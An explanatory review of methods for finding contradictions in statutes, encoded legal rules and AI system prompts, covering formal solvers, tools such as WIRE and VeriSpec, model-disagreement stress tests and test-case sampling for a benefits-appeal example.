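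Section 121 also contains a conflict, which the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky identified using Z3 and other tools. A couple who have to sell their home early because of a new job can claim a reduced exclusion. The statute applies the reduction to the limit for individuals or the limit for couples, "whichever is applicable", but does not specify which one applies if only one spouse has lived in the home for the required two years.

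*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) uses this conflict as a test. In the scenario, a husband has owned and lived in a house since 1996. His wife moves in when they marry in January 1999, and a year later they sell because her place of work has changed. If each spouse has a separate limit, he gets the full $250,000 and she gets half of that, for a total of $375,000. If they share the couple's limit and her 12 months count for both, they get half of $500,000, or $250,000.

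The researchers first asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to find the inconsistency. They used three prompts, each with and without a set of logical rules that GPT-4o had helped to write. With or without the rules, it succeeded only with the third prompt, which quoted the phrase "whichever is applicable" and suggested that the phrase was inconsistent. One answer that scored zero mentioned an unclear interaction between the reduced exclusion and the rule for couples, so a more lenient scorer might have given it some credit.

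The researchers then turned to Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. The first version of their program could not have found the conflict, because it contained only the separate reading. With GPT-5's help, they compared it with Lawsky's published code and found the missing reading and three other errors, including one that reduced the exclusion for couples who had met the two-year requirement. They did not test whether GPT-5 could find the conflict on its own.

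With both readings in place, the program showed exactly where they diverge. Suppose one spouse qualifies fully and the other has P months out of the required 24:

- Separate limits: $250,000 + $250,000 × P/24
- Shared limit: $500,000 × P/24
- Difference: $250,000 × (1 − P/24)

The difference is almost $240,000 at one month, $125,000 at 12 months and zero at 24 months. Yadamsuren and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the time since one spouse last used the exclusion. A taxpayer or drafter could use this information, which a language model's general remark about ambiguity would not provide.

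The result also depends on a choice that the statute leaves open, namely how to combine the spouses' periods under the shared limit. If we take 24 months for the husband and 12 for the wife, the possible answers are:

| Period used for the couple | Shared limit | Separate limits | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shorter (12 months) | $250,000 | $375,000 | Yes |
| The average (18 months) | $500,000 × 18/24 = $375,000 | $375,000 | No |
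| The longer (24 months) | $500,000 | $375,000 | Yes |

An encoder who happened to choose the average would have found no conflict. The researchers' tests found the same pattern, as did Lawsky's code.

Yadamsuren and colleagues report a success rate of 100 percent for the logic program and 33 percent for GPT-4o. This comparison seems unfair to GPT-4o, because it had to find the conflict, while the program already contained the two readings and only had to calculate when they differ. The study also covered only one section and one known conflict, and only one person scored the answers. Tax regulations have since settled the question in favour of separate limits.

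### Translating the law automatically

Encoding law by hand is slow. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to encode about 15 percent of Section 121, although they expected the rest to be easier. If language models could do the encoding reliably, many more agencies could afford formal checks.

The most impressive results so far are for tax forms. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, had language models translate US tax forms and their instructions into code, with a separate function for each box on a form. Their system runs the code on tax returns with known answers, finds the boxes with wrong values and has the model rewrite the functions for those boxes. With GPT-6, the finished program got every box right on 51 returns that the system had not used for corrections. When GPT-6 calculated returns directly, without writing a program, it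 got at most 66 percent completely right.

The system did less well with other models. For the 2025 tax year, it got 85 percent of returns right with Claude Opus 5.5 and none with the small open model Qwen 3.6 8B. An ordinary method, in which the model debugs its whole program, did as well as the system with GPT-6 that year and better with Claude. The high scores therefore seem to depend as much on the model as on the method.

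Han and colleagues chose forms because they are closer to software than statutes are. This also makes forms a poor place to look for conflicts, because the tax authority has usually settled them by the time it writes the instructions. For example, its guide for home sellers uses separate limits for each spouse, so a perfect translation of the guide would not contain the conflict in Section 121. The system also has no query for conflicts and only compares its results with expected ones. The 51 returns exercised about 73 percent of the branches in the code, so errors could remain in the rest.

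Translating free-standing legal statements may be harder. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to translate four legal statements into formal logic. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but expressed the wrong rule. Two of these imposed obligations on the wrong people, even though a comment in one of them described the correct result. Four statements translated by a 2023 model are weak evidence about current systems, but this type of error matters because a solver would accept the translation and check the wrong rule.

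Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a more ambitious system. A language model would translate statutes and precedents into an extended version of Catala, and a separate verifier would reject any translation that mixed up types of legal object or broke certain constraints. The verifier could also check for conflicts. As evidence that this is feasible, they cite a test in which GPT-4.1 wrote valid Catala syntax for French tax law 88.8 percent of the time. But valid syntax doesn't show that a translation is accurate, since Wiles's faulty translations also ran. The verifier could guarantee that a result follows from the encoded rules, but it would still accept a consistent misreading of the statute.

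### When the encoder has already settled the conflict

In the Catala version of the late appeal, A and B were both exceptions to the rule that the agency accepts appeals. A competent programmer who knows that the Act outranks the agency's instruction might easily write B as an exception to A instead, so that the system rejects late appeals unless illness caused the delay. On day 41 the program reaches A, finds that A's exception applies, and accepts the appeal. CUTECat could follow every path through this program and would find no conflict, because the programmer has removed it.

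Her program gives the legally correct answer, but nobody learns that the agency's instruction contradicts the Act. The instruction may still be in the staff manual, or in the system prompt of a language model that drafts the letters. If she had ranked the rules the other way, with the deadline as an exception to the illness rule, the program would reject every late appeal, including those from hospital patients. The checker would again report no problem.

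The main limit of formal checking is that it can miss contradictions the encoder has already resolved. The solver looks for cases in which the encoded rules give no answer, but an encoder trying to write a working program will naturally make sure there always is one. In the income tax example, Goutagny and colleagues resolve the conflict between the 10 and 15 percent rates by giving the lower rate priority, and they stress that lawyers should make this decision. The program then contains no sign that the tax law itself was ambiguous, unless someone leaves a note.

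Catala helps a little, because the programmer has to write the word "exception" and a reviewer can search for it. An agency could list every exception that comes from a different document than the rule it overrides, and ask a lawyer to approve each one. More strictly, it could encode each instruction exactly as written, run the check, and only then add any other priorities, recording a legal reason for each. The initial encoding would need to include priorities stated in the text ("except as provided in section 5"), since otherwise the solver would report hundreds of ordinary exceptions as conflicts.

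Both rules must also be in the encoding for the check to find a contradiction between them. In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, the program contained only the old rule on cancelling payments, so a solver would have found the program consistent.

### When two coders disagree

Having someone else encode the same law can also expose an encoder's choices. In several of the projects above, comparing two independent versions uncovered errors that a consistency check would have missed. The French simulator's code was consistent but lacked an exemption that the Catala version had. The Prolog version of Section 121 was also consistent but differed from Lawsky's in four important ways.

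Han and colleagues made a more systematic comparison, sampling 50 boxes from the tax program that Claude Opus 5.5 had written and comparing the function for each box with its counterpart in a program written by people. For 43 boxes, an AI coding tool produced a formal proof that the two functions always agree. For the other seven, it found inputs that gave different results. Six of these differences came from errors by Claude. The seventh came from an error in the human program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the instructions specified $200,000.

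Some of these differences are plain mistakes, but others come from unclear law. In *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) find that even terms defined in the European rules on truck drivers' hours, such as "driving time", cause problems for programmers. Legislators could avoid this by writing such rules in a formal language from the start, but Guintchev and colleagues note that most people subject to the law could then no longer read it.

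Ordinary working practices do not help programmers choose well. Merigoux and colleagues report that lawyers in French agencies write a specification in plain language and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute. The programmers then spend hours on the phone asking the lawyers what the specification means. Any interpretation they agree on by phone may be recorded only in the code.

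An agency could have two teams encode a statute separately, then use a solver to find facts for which their programs give different results. Each difference is either a mistake to correct or an ambiguity to refer to a lawyer. This roughly doubles the encoding work, and it will not reveal a misreading that both teams share, which is more likely if they work from the same specification.

### Vague words and discretion

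A solver treats *ill* as either true or false, but it cannot determine whether a migraine counts as being ill. Legal theorists call this kind of vagueness open texture. A word such as "reasonable" has clear cases and doubtful ones, and no definition settles all the doubtful ones in advance.

A formal check can sometimes work even when a rule uses a vague term. Any sensible definition of illness includes a person in hospital, so A and B conflict whichever definition a court adopts. The agency can find and fix the conflict without first deciding whether a migraine counts as an illness.

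Vague wording causes more trouble when two rules use different terms. Suppose one rule rejects a late appeal if the claimant has no "reasonable excuse", and another accepts it if the claimant has "good cause". An encoder who thinks the phrases mean the same thing will use one variable for both, and the solver will find no conflict. If the encoder uses two variables, the solver will find a conflict when a claimant has good cause but no reasonable excuse. Both encodings are logically sound, and the statute may not show which is right.

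Heydari and Leowald, drawing on work by the philosopher John Horty, suggest that this problem may shrink over time. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a "vehicle" banned from a park because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. The court has ranked danger above recreation, so it must also ban a motorised scooter. An ambulance raises a consideration that the court has not yet ranked, so whether the ban covers it remains open. As precedents accumulate, fewer questions remain open and an encoder can write down more of the ranking. This seems plausible for areas with many published judgments. Benefit claims are often too small to reach a court that publishes its reasons, so encoders in that area would have far fewer precedents to use.

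Discretion is awkward for a different reason. When Australia's Parliament changed "must cancel" to "may cancel", cancelling remained a permitted outcome. Even if someone had encoded the new section and compared it with the old program, the query for facts that leave no permitted outcome would have found nothing, since the program's answer was one that the Act allowed. The encoder would have needed to add the step that the Act now required:

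cancel → an official has considered whether to cancel

The program cancelled payments before anyone could consider this, so it would have broken the new rule in every case. The solver can find such a conflict once someone adds the rule, but a lawyer first has to recognise that "may" creates a duty to consider.

### What a proof leaves open

Formal methods can prove that a program meets its specification for all possible inputs, which testing usually cannot do. But a person writes the specification, and the law's intent is not available in formal notation to compare it with. The proof therefore doesn't show whether the specification matches the law.

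Merigoux and colleagues proved that a core step in translating Catala into ordinary code preserves the program's meaning. In the process, they discovered that the theorem they had first tried to prove was false. But the proof also covers programs that misread the statute, and the translation preserves those errors too. Similarly, if Claude had made the same $400,000 error as the human programmers, a proof would have confirmed that the two functions agree.

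Somebody therefore has to read the specification and compare it with the law, which is difficult even for people with legal training. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 French law students a Catala version of part of Section 121 with a "less than or equal to" sign deliberately reversed. After a short introduction and a discussion, seven students were willing to certify that the code did exactly what the law required. Only two of the seven spotted the reversed sign. The students were reading foreign tax law, and the researchers found the result encouraging after a two-hour session, but five students still certified code with a serious error.

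Supporters of formalization can reply that an agency has the same problem with every other method, and that writing rules formally at least forces people to state their assumptions. To encode the first paragraph of Section 121, a programmer has to specify how many days are in two years and whether the seller must have owned the house and lived in it at the same time. (Two years is 730 days, and the periods of ownership and residence need not overlap.) Programmers who write ordinary code make the same choices, often without noticing or recording them.

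This reply is a fairly convincing argument for encoding the law, but it does not justify calling the result provably correct. In both French examples, people found the problem while encoding or comparing the rules, and the automated search later found one of the two problems again. So an agency that buys a checking tool but hurries the encoding would probably miss much of the benefit. The search becomes more valuable once a careful encoding exists, because the tool can repeat it whenever the law changes, even if the lawyers and programmers who did the original work have moved on.

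## Can conflicts be found in instructions written in plain language?

Software can find some conflicts in a system prompt before the system decides any cases, but people still have to confirm them. A prompt is harder to check than a program because its rules are ordinary sentences, which several people may have added at different times. Researchers have tried translating these sentences into logic, reading them for contradictions, and looking for requests that models answer very differently.

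### From a prompt to a list of suspects

Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Diagnosing Live Within-Policy Instruction Conflicts in LLM Agents with Witnessed Resolution Profiles*, combined a solver with tests on real models. Their tool, WIRE, looks for two rules in the same prompt that a realistic request could bring into conflict. They ran it on six public prompts, written for ChatGPT, Google's Gemini Diffusion and four AI agents that mostly write software. One of the prompts contained these two rules:

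- If the code needs refactoring (rewriting to make it more efficient), refactor it.
- If the user asks for a feature that already exists, say so and do not modify the code.

WIRE processes a prompt in five steps:

1. It copies every sentence that imposes a lasting rule, and leaves out headings, explanations and most examples.
2. It rewrites each rule as one or more clauses. A clause states when the rule applies, whether it requires or forbids something, and which decision it concerns. Both of the rules above concern editing files.
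3. It compares the clauses in pairs and skips those that concern different decisions or could not clash. For the rest, a solver checks whether some situation would trigger both clauses. Here, it would be a request for an existing feature in code that needs refactoring.
4. It turns this situation into a witness case. It searches public collections of user requests for one that fits, adds a sentence or two to a near miss, or writes a new request. A language model then confirms that both rules apply.
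5. It gives models the original prompt and the witness case, normally five times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges every answer against the original wording of both rules.

The six prompts contained 276 rules, which WIRE divided into 560 clauses. It made 30,944 comparisons between clauses and flagged 170 pairs of rules as suspicious, about 2 percent of the 7,828 possible pairs of rules from the same prompt. It then built 1,402 witness cases for the suspicious pairs. A person could read 170 pairs, but reading all 7,828 would be impractical. Model fees came to about $374.

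### What the models did

A model can obey both rules, only the earlier one, only the later one, or neither. In the refactoring example, a model could break both rules by writing the existing feature again without refactoring anything. The researchers counted a trial only if both rules still applied after the model answered and the judge could tell whether the model had obeyed each rule.

| Rules obeyed | Refactoring example (120 runs) | All six prompts (13,335 trials) |
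|---|---|---|
| Both | 28% | 35.4% |
| Earlier rule only | 22% | 17.7% |
| Later rule only | 21% | 24.4% |
| Neither | 29% | 22.5% |

Overall, the models broke at least one rule in 64.6 percent of trials. Which rule they obeyed varied from prompt to prompt. With ChatGPT's prompt, GPT-5 obeyed only the later rule in 41.7 percent of trials and only the earlier one in 9.3 percent. With the Gemini Diffusion prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed only the earlier rule in 45.8 percent and only the later one in 5.3 percent. The researchers did not change the order of the rules, so these figures do not show that position caused the difference.

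Results also varied by model. With the prompt for Lovable, an agent that builds apps, Llama-4-Scout obeyed both rules in 10.8 percent of trials and MiniMax-M2 in 35.9 percent. Letting the models call simulated tools instead of only describing what they would do raised the rate from 26 to 40 percent for one prompt, but only from 20 to 22.5 percent for another. An agency should therefore test the model it will use, inside the finished software.

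### What the 64.6 percent means

WIRE selects requests that trigger two rules that might clash. Real users may seldom send such requests, so its results don't measure how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

The figure also does not prove that conflicts caused the failures, because models sometimes break a rule even when nothing conflicts with it. Yan and colleagues say they did not run the control tests needed to separate the two causes, such as giving the model each rule alone or compatible pairs of similar difficulty.

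In their totals, the models obeyed the earlier rule in 53.1 percent of trials and the later rule in 59.8 percent. If obeying one rule had no effect on obeying the other, they would have obeyed both in about 32 percent of trials. They obeyed both in 35.4 percent, whereas direct contradictions should push the figure well below 32 percent. The totals combine many rules and models, so they could easily hide some real conflicts. But models that often fail to follow compatible rules would produce roughly the same totals.

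Some of the 170 pairs were probably not conflicts in the strict sense, because a model could obey both rules. For example, ChatGPT's prompt tells the model to create ordinary images immediately without asking questions, but to ask for a photo if the image will include the user. One witness case requests a picture of the Eiffel Tower and a portrait of the user in front of it. The model can follow both rules by creating the first picture and asking for a photo for the second. GPT-5 sometimes got one or both parts wrong, which shows that it had difficulty following two rules at once, not that the rules contradict each other.

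A human rater checked samples from several stages without seeing the software's verdicts:

| Stage | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying rules | 80 rules | 95.0% faithful to the prompt |
| Encoding rules | 80 rules | 93.8% faithful |
| Dismissing pairs | 80 dismissed pairs | No confirmed missed conflicts |
| Judging answers | 1,864 labels on 466 answers | 84.2% agreement with the rater |

These are good results for the early stages. However, with no misses found in 80 pairs, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 4 percent, and WIRE dismissed some 30,000 comparisons. The judging is weaker. Each answer needed four labels, two for whether the rules applied and two for whether the model obeyed them. If disagreements were independent, the judge and the rater would agree on all four labels for only about half of the answers. The overall percentages are therefore more reliable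 than the verdict on any single answer.

### Applying the steps to the late appeal

An agency could use the same steps on the late-appeal prompt, which contains the instructions "Apply the 30-day deadline to everyone and give no weight to personal circumstances" and "Apply the Act". In the first step, the tool would copy both instructions but miss the illness exception, because it is in the Act, not in the prompt. Without a clause about illness, the solver would find no conflict.

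The agency would therefore have to add the relevant sections of the Act to the text it checks. It can do this with WIRE, which can treat several standing texts as a single prompt. This is harder if search software selects sections of the Act for each case, because someone would have to predict which sections the model will receive.

With the Act included, a good encoding would resemble the formulas a programmer would write by hand. The agency's clause and the Act's clause would both concern the decision to accept, so WIRE would pass them to the solver, which would find the conflict. But if the tool encoded only the second half of the agency's instruction, as a ban on considering personal circumstances, that clause would concern what the system may consider, while the Act's clause would concern the outcome. WIRE would then probably skip the pair without running the solver.

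To build a witness case, the agency could search its past appeals for a late one that mentions illness, or take an ordinary appeal that arrived on day 41 and add "I was in hospital from day 25 to day 40." It would then run the model on the case several times. If the model accepts the appeal, it follows only the Act. If it rejects the appeal solely because it was late, it follows only the agency's instruction. If it rejects the appeal because the illness was not serious enough, it violates both.

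No answer can obey both instructions, so the judge is wrong if it marks an answer as obeying both. An agency could use cases like this to measure its judge's errors.

The agency could easily add the missing control by removing its deadline instruction from the prompt and running the same appeal again. If the model rejects the appeal in all ten runs with the instruction and accepts it in all ten without it, the instruction almost certainly causes the rejections.

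### Reading a prompt for contradictions

In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the prompts of three coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI) without testing how models behaved under them. Claude Code's prompt was by far the longest, at 1,490 lines. Mason divided it into 56 blocks and labelled each by topic and by whether it commands, forbids, advises or informs. Mason then used five rules to find suspicious pairs of blocks, such as a command and a ban on the same topic.

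This produced 21 patterns. Only four were direct contradictions, and all four concerned TodoWrite, a tool the agent uses to keep a task list. The prompt required the agent to always use TodoWrite, but also to never use it while saving code changes or preparing them for review. Another 13 patterns repeated a rule in slightly different words, which is harmless until someone edits one copy and forgets the others. Of the remaining four, two were cases of unclear priority and two were cases of hidden dependence between rules.

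According to Mason, a simple program could detect 20 of the 21 patterns without a language model. The exception arose because a planning mode restricts the file-editing tools and a general rule bans the obvious alternative. This is encouraging for agencies, but the program would need labelled blocks, which Mason labelled by hand. Nobody else labelled the prompt independently, so 20 out of 21 does not measure accuracy.

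Mason also had language models read all three prompts and note anything interesting. Each model received the earlier models' notes and an instruction not to repeat them. Ten models made 116 observations on Claude Code's prompt, and two or three models made 15 and 21 on the shorter ones. The readings cost $0.27, excluding one covered by a subscription and Mason's own work on the 21 patterns.

Some of these observations describe real design problems. Gemini CLI's prompt required a one-sentence explanation before every tool call, but it also required replies to be shorter than three lines and not to narrate tool use. No reply could follow both instructions on a task that needed several tools. The agent also condensed long conversations into a fixed format with no field for preferences the user had asked it to save. An automated legal system that condenses case files could lose the record of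 a claimant's illness in the same way.

In October 2026 Mason published three corrections. The February 2026 measurements did not change.

- The first version said that reading stopped on all three prompts only when three models in a row saw no need to continue. This was true only for Claude Code. The other two readings stopped after one such vote.
- The first version named human review and agreement between models as safeguards against invented observations. Mason had kept no record of a human verdict on each observation, and the models could not confirm one another's findings because their instructions told them not to repeat any. Nobody therefore knows how many of the 152 observations are correct.
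- Mason withdrew the claim that different models find different kinds of problem, and now presents it as a hypothesis. The ban on repetition could have produced the same variety, and Mason had not run one model repeatedly as a comparison.

The four TodoWrite contradictions do not depend on the withdrawn claims, since anyone can check them against the prompt.

### Should the model that decides cases also check the prompt?

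Mason argues that the agent that resolves a conflict cannot be the one that detects it. On this view, a model that can work around contradictory instructions will do so without noticing the contradiction.

But many of the models in *ConInstruct* that ignored conflicts while writing could recognise them when asked, so finding conflicts seems to depend more on the task than on the model. Mason's own data support this. Claude Code runs on Claude models, yet Claude Opus 4.6 made 21 observations about Claude Code's prompt, more than any other reader. This is only moderate evidence, because Opus went first, with no earlier notes to avoid repeating, and nobody recorded which observations were right. It is still hard to reconcile with the claim that a model cannot audit a prompt written for it.

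A separate audit can also miss conflicts. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes a test in which two models had to name any coding rules in a list that conflicted with a new one. In five attempts, neither model identified a real conflict between two rules that had no words in common. Re-running a saved input exposed the conflict immediately, because a correct result of 29.75 turned into an error. Of eleven pairs of rules deliberately written to conflict, one model identified nine and the other five. The late appeal poses the same difficulty.

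An agency should therefore run the audit as a separate task. Using a different model as well seems sensible, in case the first one always misses the same kind of conflict, but there is little evidence for this.

### Disagreement between models as a warning sign

Researchers can use a stress test to search for unclear rules without comparing the rules in pairs. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that models answered very differently. They reasoned that models trained on the same clear model specification should respond in similar ways.

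The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "social equity" and "business effectiveness". They sampled 150,000 random pairs and had three models write requests in which the two values conflicted. One request asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. The models also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. This produced over 410,000 requests, from which the researchers selected a varied set of 300,000.

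Twelve models answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and scored the models' answers on this scale. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores, taking the higher figure of the two values. They set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which is the standard deviation when two models score 3 and 6. More than 70,000 requests showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

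The researchers then graded five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five failed together on 1.1 percent of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1 percent of those that caused high disagreement among them. The rate was 0.7 percent where disagreement was lowest and 9.7 percent where it was highest. The researchers treat these shared failures as a sign of a problem in the specification. Some of the cases involved contradictions. For example, the instruction to assume that users have good intentions could clash with safety rules when a user asked for risky information that might have a legitimate research use.

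Disagreement between models therefore narrows the search for contradictions, but it usually does not indicate one. Even on the most divisive requests, at least one model gave an acceptable answer about 90 percent of the time, so in those cases the specification allowed an answer. Large differences between acceptable answers can still show that the rules are vague. For a benefits agency, vagueness could be almost as serious as a contradiction, because claimants in the same circumstances might get different results.

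The grading was also uncertain. Three models graded the answers, and each pair agreed on between 67.5 and 76.8 percent of them. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of answers as problematic and o3 flagged 35.5 percent, so those two would have agreed on about half by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 for all three. The 9.7 percent figure uses the graders' majority verdict. When an objection from any one grader counted as a failure, the figure rose to 49.4 percent.

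Zhang and colleagues note that Claude models did most of the judging of disagreement, and that training and other factors may also explain why models differ. Missing a real conflict is probably more dangerous for a legal system than a false alarm, and measuring disagreement will miss a conflict that every model resolves in the same way. In *FCP* (2026), researchers planted a conflict in the instructions for an online store's returns assistant. When a customer asked for a human, the assistant had to hand over at once and also ask whether the customer needed anything else. All three models broke the literal instructions in the same way. A solver had found the conflict in 0.18 seconds, before any model ran.

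An agency that ran the late appeal through five models and received five rejections might conclude that its prompt was clear.

### Checking the specification's own text

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* by looking for conflicts in the text itself. They also object to translating such documents into logic, because the translation tends to lose the differences between "may", "must" and "should". These differences matter in legal systems. In Australia, replacing "must" with "may" made hundreds of benefit cancellations unlawful.

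The VeriSpec tool keeps the rules in English. It extracted 405 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, along with the examples and exceptions needed to interpret them, and sorted them into 32 groups of related rules. A language model then looked for conflicts in each group. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolved the conflict.

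The tool reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five of them by hand. In one, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. Under one rule, the model should not change anything the user did not ask it to change, but under another, code should normally run. Each confirmed conflict cost $11.12 in model fees. OpenAI's developers responded positively and started internal discussions.

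An agency could tolerate eight false alarms out of 13, because a lawyer could review them in an afternoon. More seriously, VeriSpec compares only rules of the same rank, since the Model Spec already determines which rule prevails when ranks differ. In a legal system, that ranking may itself be wrong. For example, if the agency's instruction outranks a statute that the model retrieves, VeriSpec would not compare them.

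### Conflicts these methods can miss

WIRE, Mason's labelled blocks and VeriSpec's definition of a conflict all compare two rules at a time, but some conflicts arise only among three or more. Suppose a prompt tells the system to accept late appeals caused by illness, to ask for a medical certificate before accepting one, and never to ask claimants for medical documents. The system can follow any two of these instructions but not all three, because it has to accept the appeal but is not allowed to ask for the certificate it must request first. A model reading the whole prompt might detect this conflict, and a solver could find it if someone encoded all the instructions together. The stress test also combines only two values in each request, so it would reveal a three-way conflict only by luck.

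Soft preferences such as "keep letters short where possible" and "explain decisions fully" do not strictly contradict each other, because a letter can partly satisfy both. WIRE records such preferences but leaves them out of its conflict count, and Mason's rule for direct contradictions covers only commands and bans. The stress test suits them better because it measures how far each answer favours one value. A claimant who receives two sentences of reasons instead of two pages may not know why she lost, so an agency should check these compromises too.

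Unstated exceptions can cause false alarms. A lawyer might read the TodoWrite rule "never use it when saving code changes" as an exception to "always use it" rather than a contradiction. WIRE would probably flag such a pair, as Mason did. In the stress test, models that assumed different exceptions would disagree, but the disagreement alone would not show why.

Tests suggest that stating the exception is still worthwhile. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) gave several models Claude Code's prompt in four languages and tested whether they followed the rule against using TodoWrite. Claude Haiku 4.5 always followed it when the prompt was in English and never when it was in Mandarin, while Gemini Flash 2.0 did the reverse. Rewriting the rule as a plain list, with TodoWrite marked "disabled", fixed the problem for Haiku but not for Gemini. Each test had only three runs, so the exact scores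 are not very reliable. But an agency that works in two languages should not assume a prompt that works in one will work in the other.

Mason also removed instructions one at a time, a control the WIRE study lacked. In English, every removal reduced how well Haiku followed the prompt overall, while in Spanish most removals improved it. Deleting a suspicious rule can therefore have side effects, so an agency would need to repeat its other tests afterwards.

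### Checking the answer before it goes out

A later check can catch some failures that a review of the prompt missed. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ELCD, a detector that examines a model's internal activity after the model has written an answer but before the user receives it. ELCD was trained on cases in which a user's request clashed with the system prompt over matters such as format, language or length. When set to catch 95 percent of violations by Mistral-7B, a small open model, ELCD wrongly flagged 2.67 percent of compliant answers on familiar kinds of task and 16.59 percent on new kinds.

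An agency could use ELCD only with a model whose internal activity it can read, which rules out most commercial services. The detector would also be little help with the late appeal. It checks for answers that break the system prompt, but both conflicting instructions are in that prompt, so every possible answer breaks one of them.

### No published test on a legal prompt

All these studies used coding agents, general-purpose assistants or, in one case, a shop's returns assistant. No published study appears to have tested the prompt of a legal decision system for conflicts. The methods may work less well on such a prompt, because it can bring in a whole statute with a short reference and because legal rules rely heavily on words such as "reasonable". The methods could work better if lawyers have drafted the rules carefully.

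One reason for the gap may be that companies and agencies seldom publish their prompts. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial products. It classified each instruction as protecting users or working against their interests, and found that about 40 percent of the products had at least one that worked against users. It did not test whether the instructions conflicted with each other.

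Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors review prompts confidentially before deployment. Auditors could then check prompts that are kept secret, but they would need to compare the instructions with one another and with the law. If they rated each instruction separately, they would probably approve the late-appeal prompt, because "apply the deadline to everyone" and "apply the Act" both look like safeguards for the claimant.

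## What can test cases reveal before deployment?

Testing means running the finished system on a set of cases and checking the results. It can show how the system settles a conflict, but only if one of the cases triggers that conflict. A random selection of past cases therefore works badly for conflicts that seldom arise.

### Why random samples miss conflicts

If 8 percent of appeals arrive late, and illness caused the delay in 5 percent of those, the 30-day deadline conflicts with the Act in 0.4 percent of all appeals (0.08 × 0.05).

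Each randomly chosen appeal has a 99.6 percent chance of not triggering the conflict. For a sample of 200, the chance that none of them does is:

0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

So an agency that tested 200 random appeals would have about a 45 percent chance of learning nothing about the conflict. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one witness case, it needs a sample of n appeals for which 0.996ⁿ is at most 0.05:

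n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.996 ≈ 747.4

That means 748 appeals. If a lawyer needs 20 minutes to work out the correct outcome of each, the job takes about 250 hours and yields three witness cases on average.

Overall accuracy also hides the problem. A system that rejected everyone who was late because of illness but decided every other appeal correctly would be 99.6 percent accurate. If the agency handles 10,000 appeals a year, 40 people who were late because of illness would lose their right to be heard.

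The agency can do better by sampling only late appeals. Illness caused 5 percent of those delays, so a sample of 59 late appeals has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case that exposes the conflict. The tester has to suspect that the deadline may cause trouble, but doesn't need to think of illness.

Building a witness case takes even less work, whether a tester writes it by hand or generates it with a tool such as WIRE or CUTECat. With little extra work, the tester can add appeals that arrive on days 30 and 31, and one from a claimant who left hospital on day 5 and then forgot the deadline. However, people build witness cases only for conflicts they already suspect. Real appeals contain facts that nobody in the office would have invented, so a random sample of them is still worth running too.

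A published evaluation has the same weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could check the formal requirements of Polish procurement appeals, including the filing deadline. It used 101 past cases, but only 4 percent of the appeals were late. A system that treated every appeal as timely would have been right about 96 percent of the time. A system that misjudged half of all late appeals would still have had a 6 percent chance of judging four late appeals correctly.

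### Who decides the expected answer?

A tester also needs an expected answer, set in advance, to compare with the result. This is easy to supply for most appeals, but in a witness case the expected answer may be the point in dispute.

For the appeal on day 41, a tester who works from the agency's manual would expect "reject" and one who works from the Act would expect "accept", so a system that follows the manual would pass the first tester's check and fail the second's. Australia's employment department tested its software as the first tester would, against business rules that had fallen behind the statute. If the two testers compared their expected answers, they would discover the conflict without running the system.

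Past decisions are an easy source of expected answers, but they include the mistakes of the officials who made them. If the agency's staff have wrongly rejected sick claimants for years, a system that does the same will look accurate.

Sometimes nobody can supply a single correct outcome, because the law is unclear or grants discretion. The expected answer can then be a step, such as "send this appeal to an official and say which two instructions conflict". If the agency "may" accept a late appeal under the law, the tester could allow either outcome but require evidence that someone considered the claimant's circumstances first.

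It is also safer to write the expected answer before anyone reads the system's draft. Karp and colleagues had language models write judgments for the exam that qualifies people to sit on Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears procurement disputes. At first glance, the drafts seemed legally sound even to the examiners, who found the errors when they read more closely.

### Tests that need less than a full answer

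A tester can often say how two results should relate without knowing what either should be. Software engineers call checking that relationship metamorphic testing. For example, an expert may need hours to work out the correct tax on a complicated return. But US law gives blind taxpayers a larger standard deduction, so anyone can copy the return, mark the taxpayer as blind and check that the tax software doesn't calculate a higher tax.

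This kind of test catches only errors that break the relation it checks. For example, a couple's exclusion under Section 121 should never shrink when the wife has lived in the house for an extra month. That holds whether the spouses have separate limits or share one, so a program would pass the test under either reading, and the result wouldn't reveal which one the programmer chose.

Two relations are especially useful for legal decisions. If the tester changes a legally irrelevant fact, such as the claimant's name, the result should stay the same. If the tester changes a legally decisive fact, the result should change in the right direction. The first mainly tests impartiality, and the second tests legal compliance.

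Two tests use the appeal on day 41. In the first, the claimant was in hospital, and the tester changes her name from Smith to Okafor. In the second, the tester keeps the name Smith and changes the reason for the delay from forgetting to a hospital stay.

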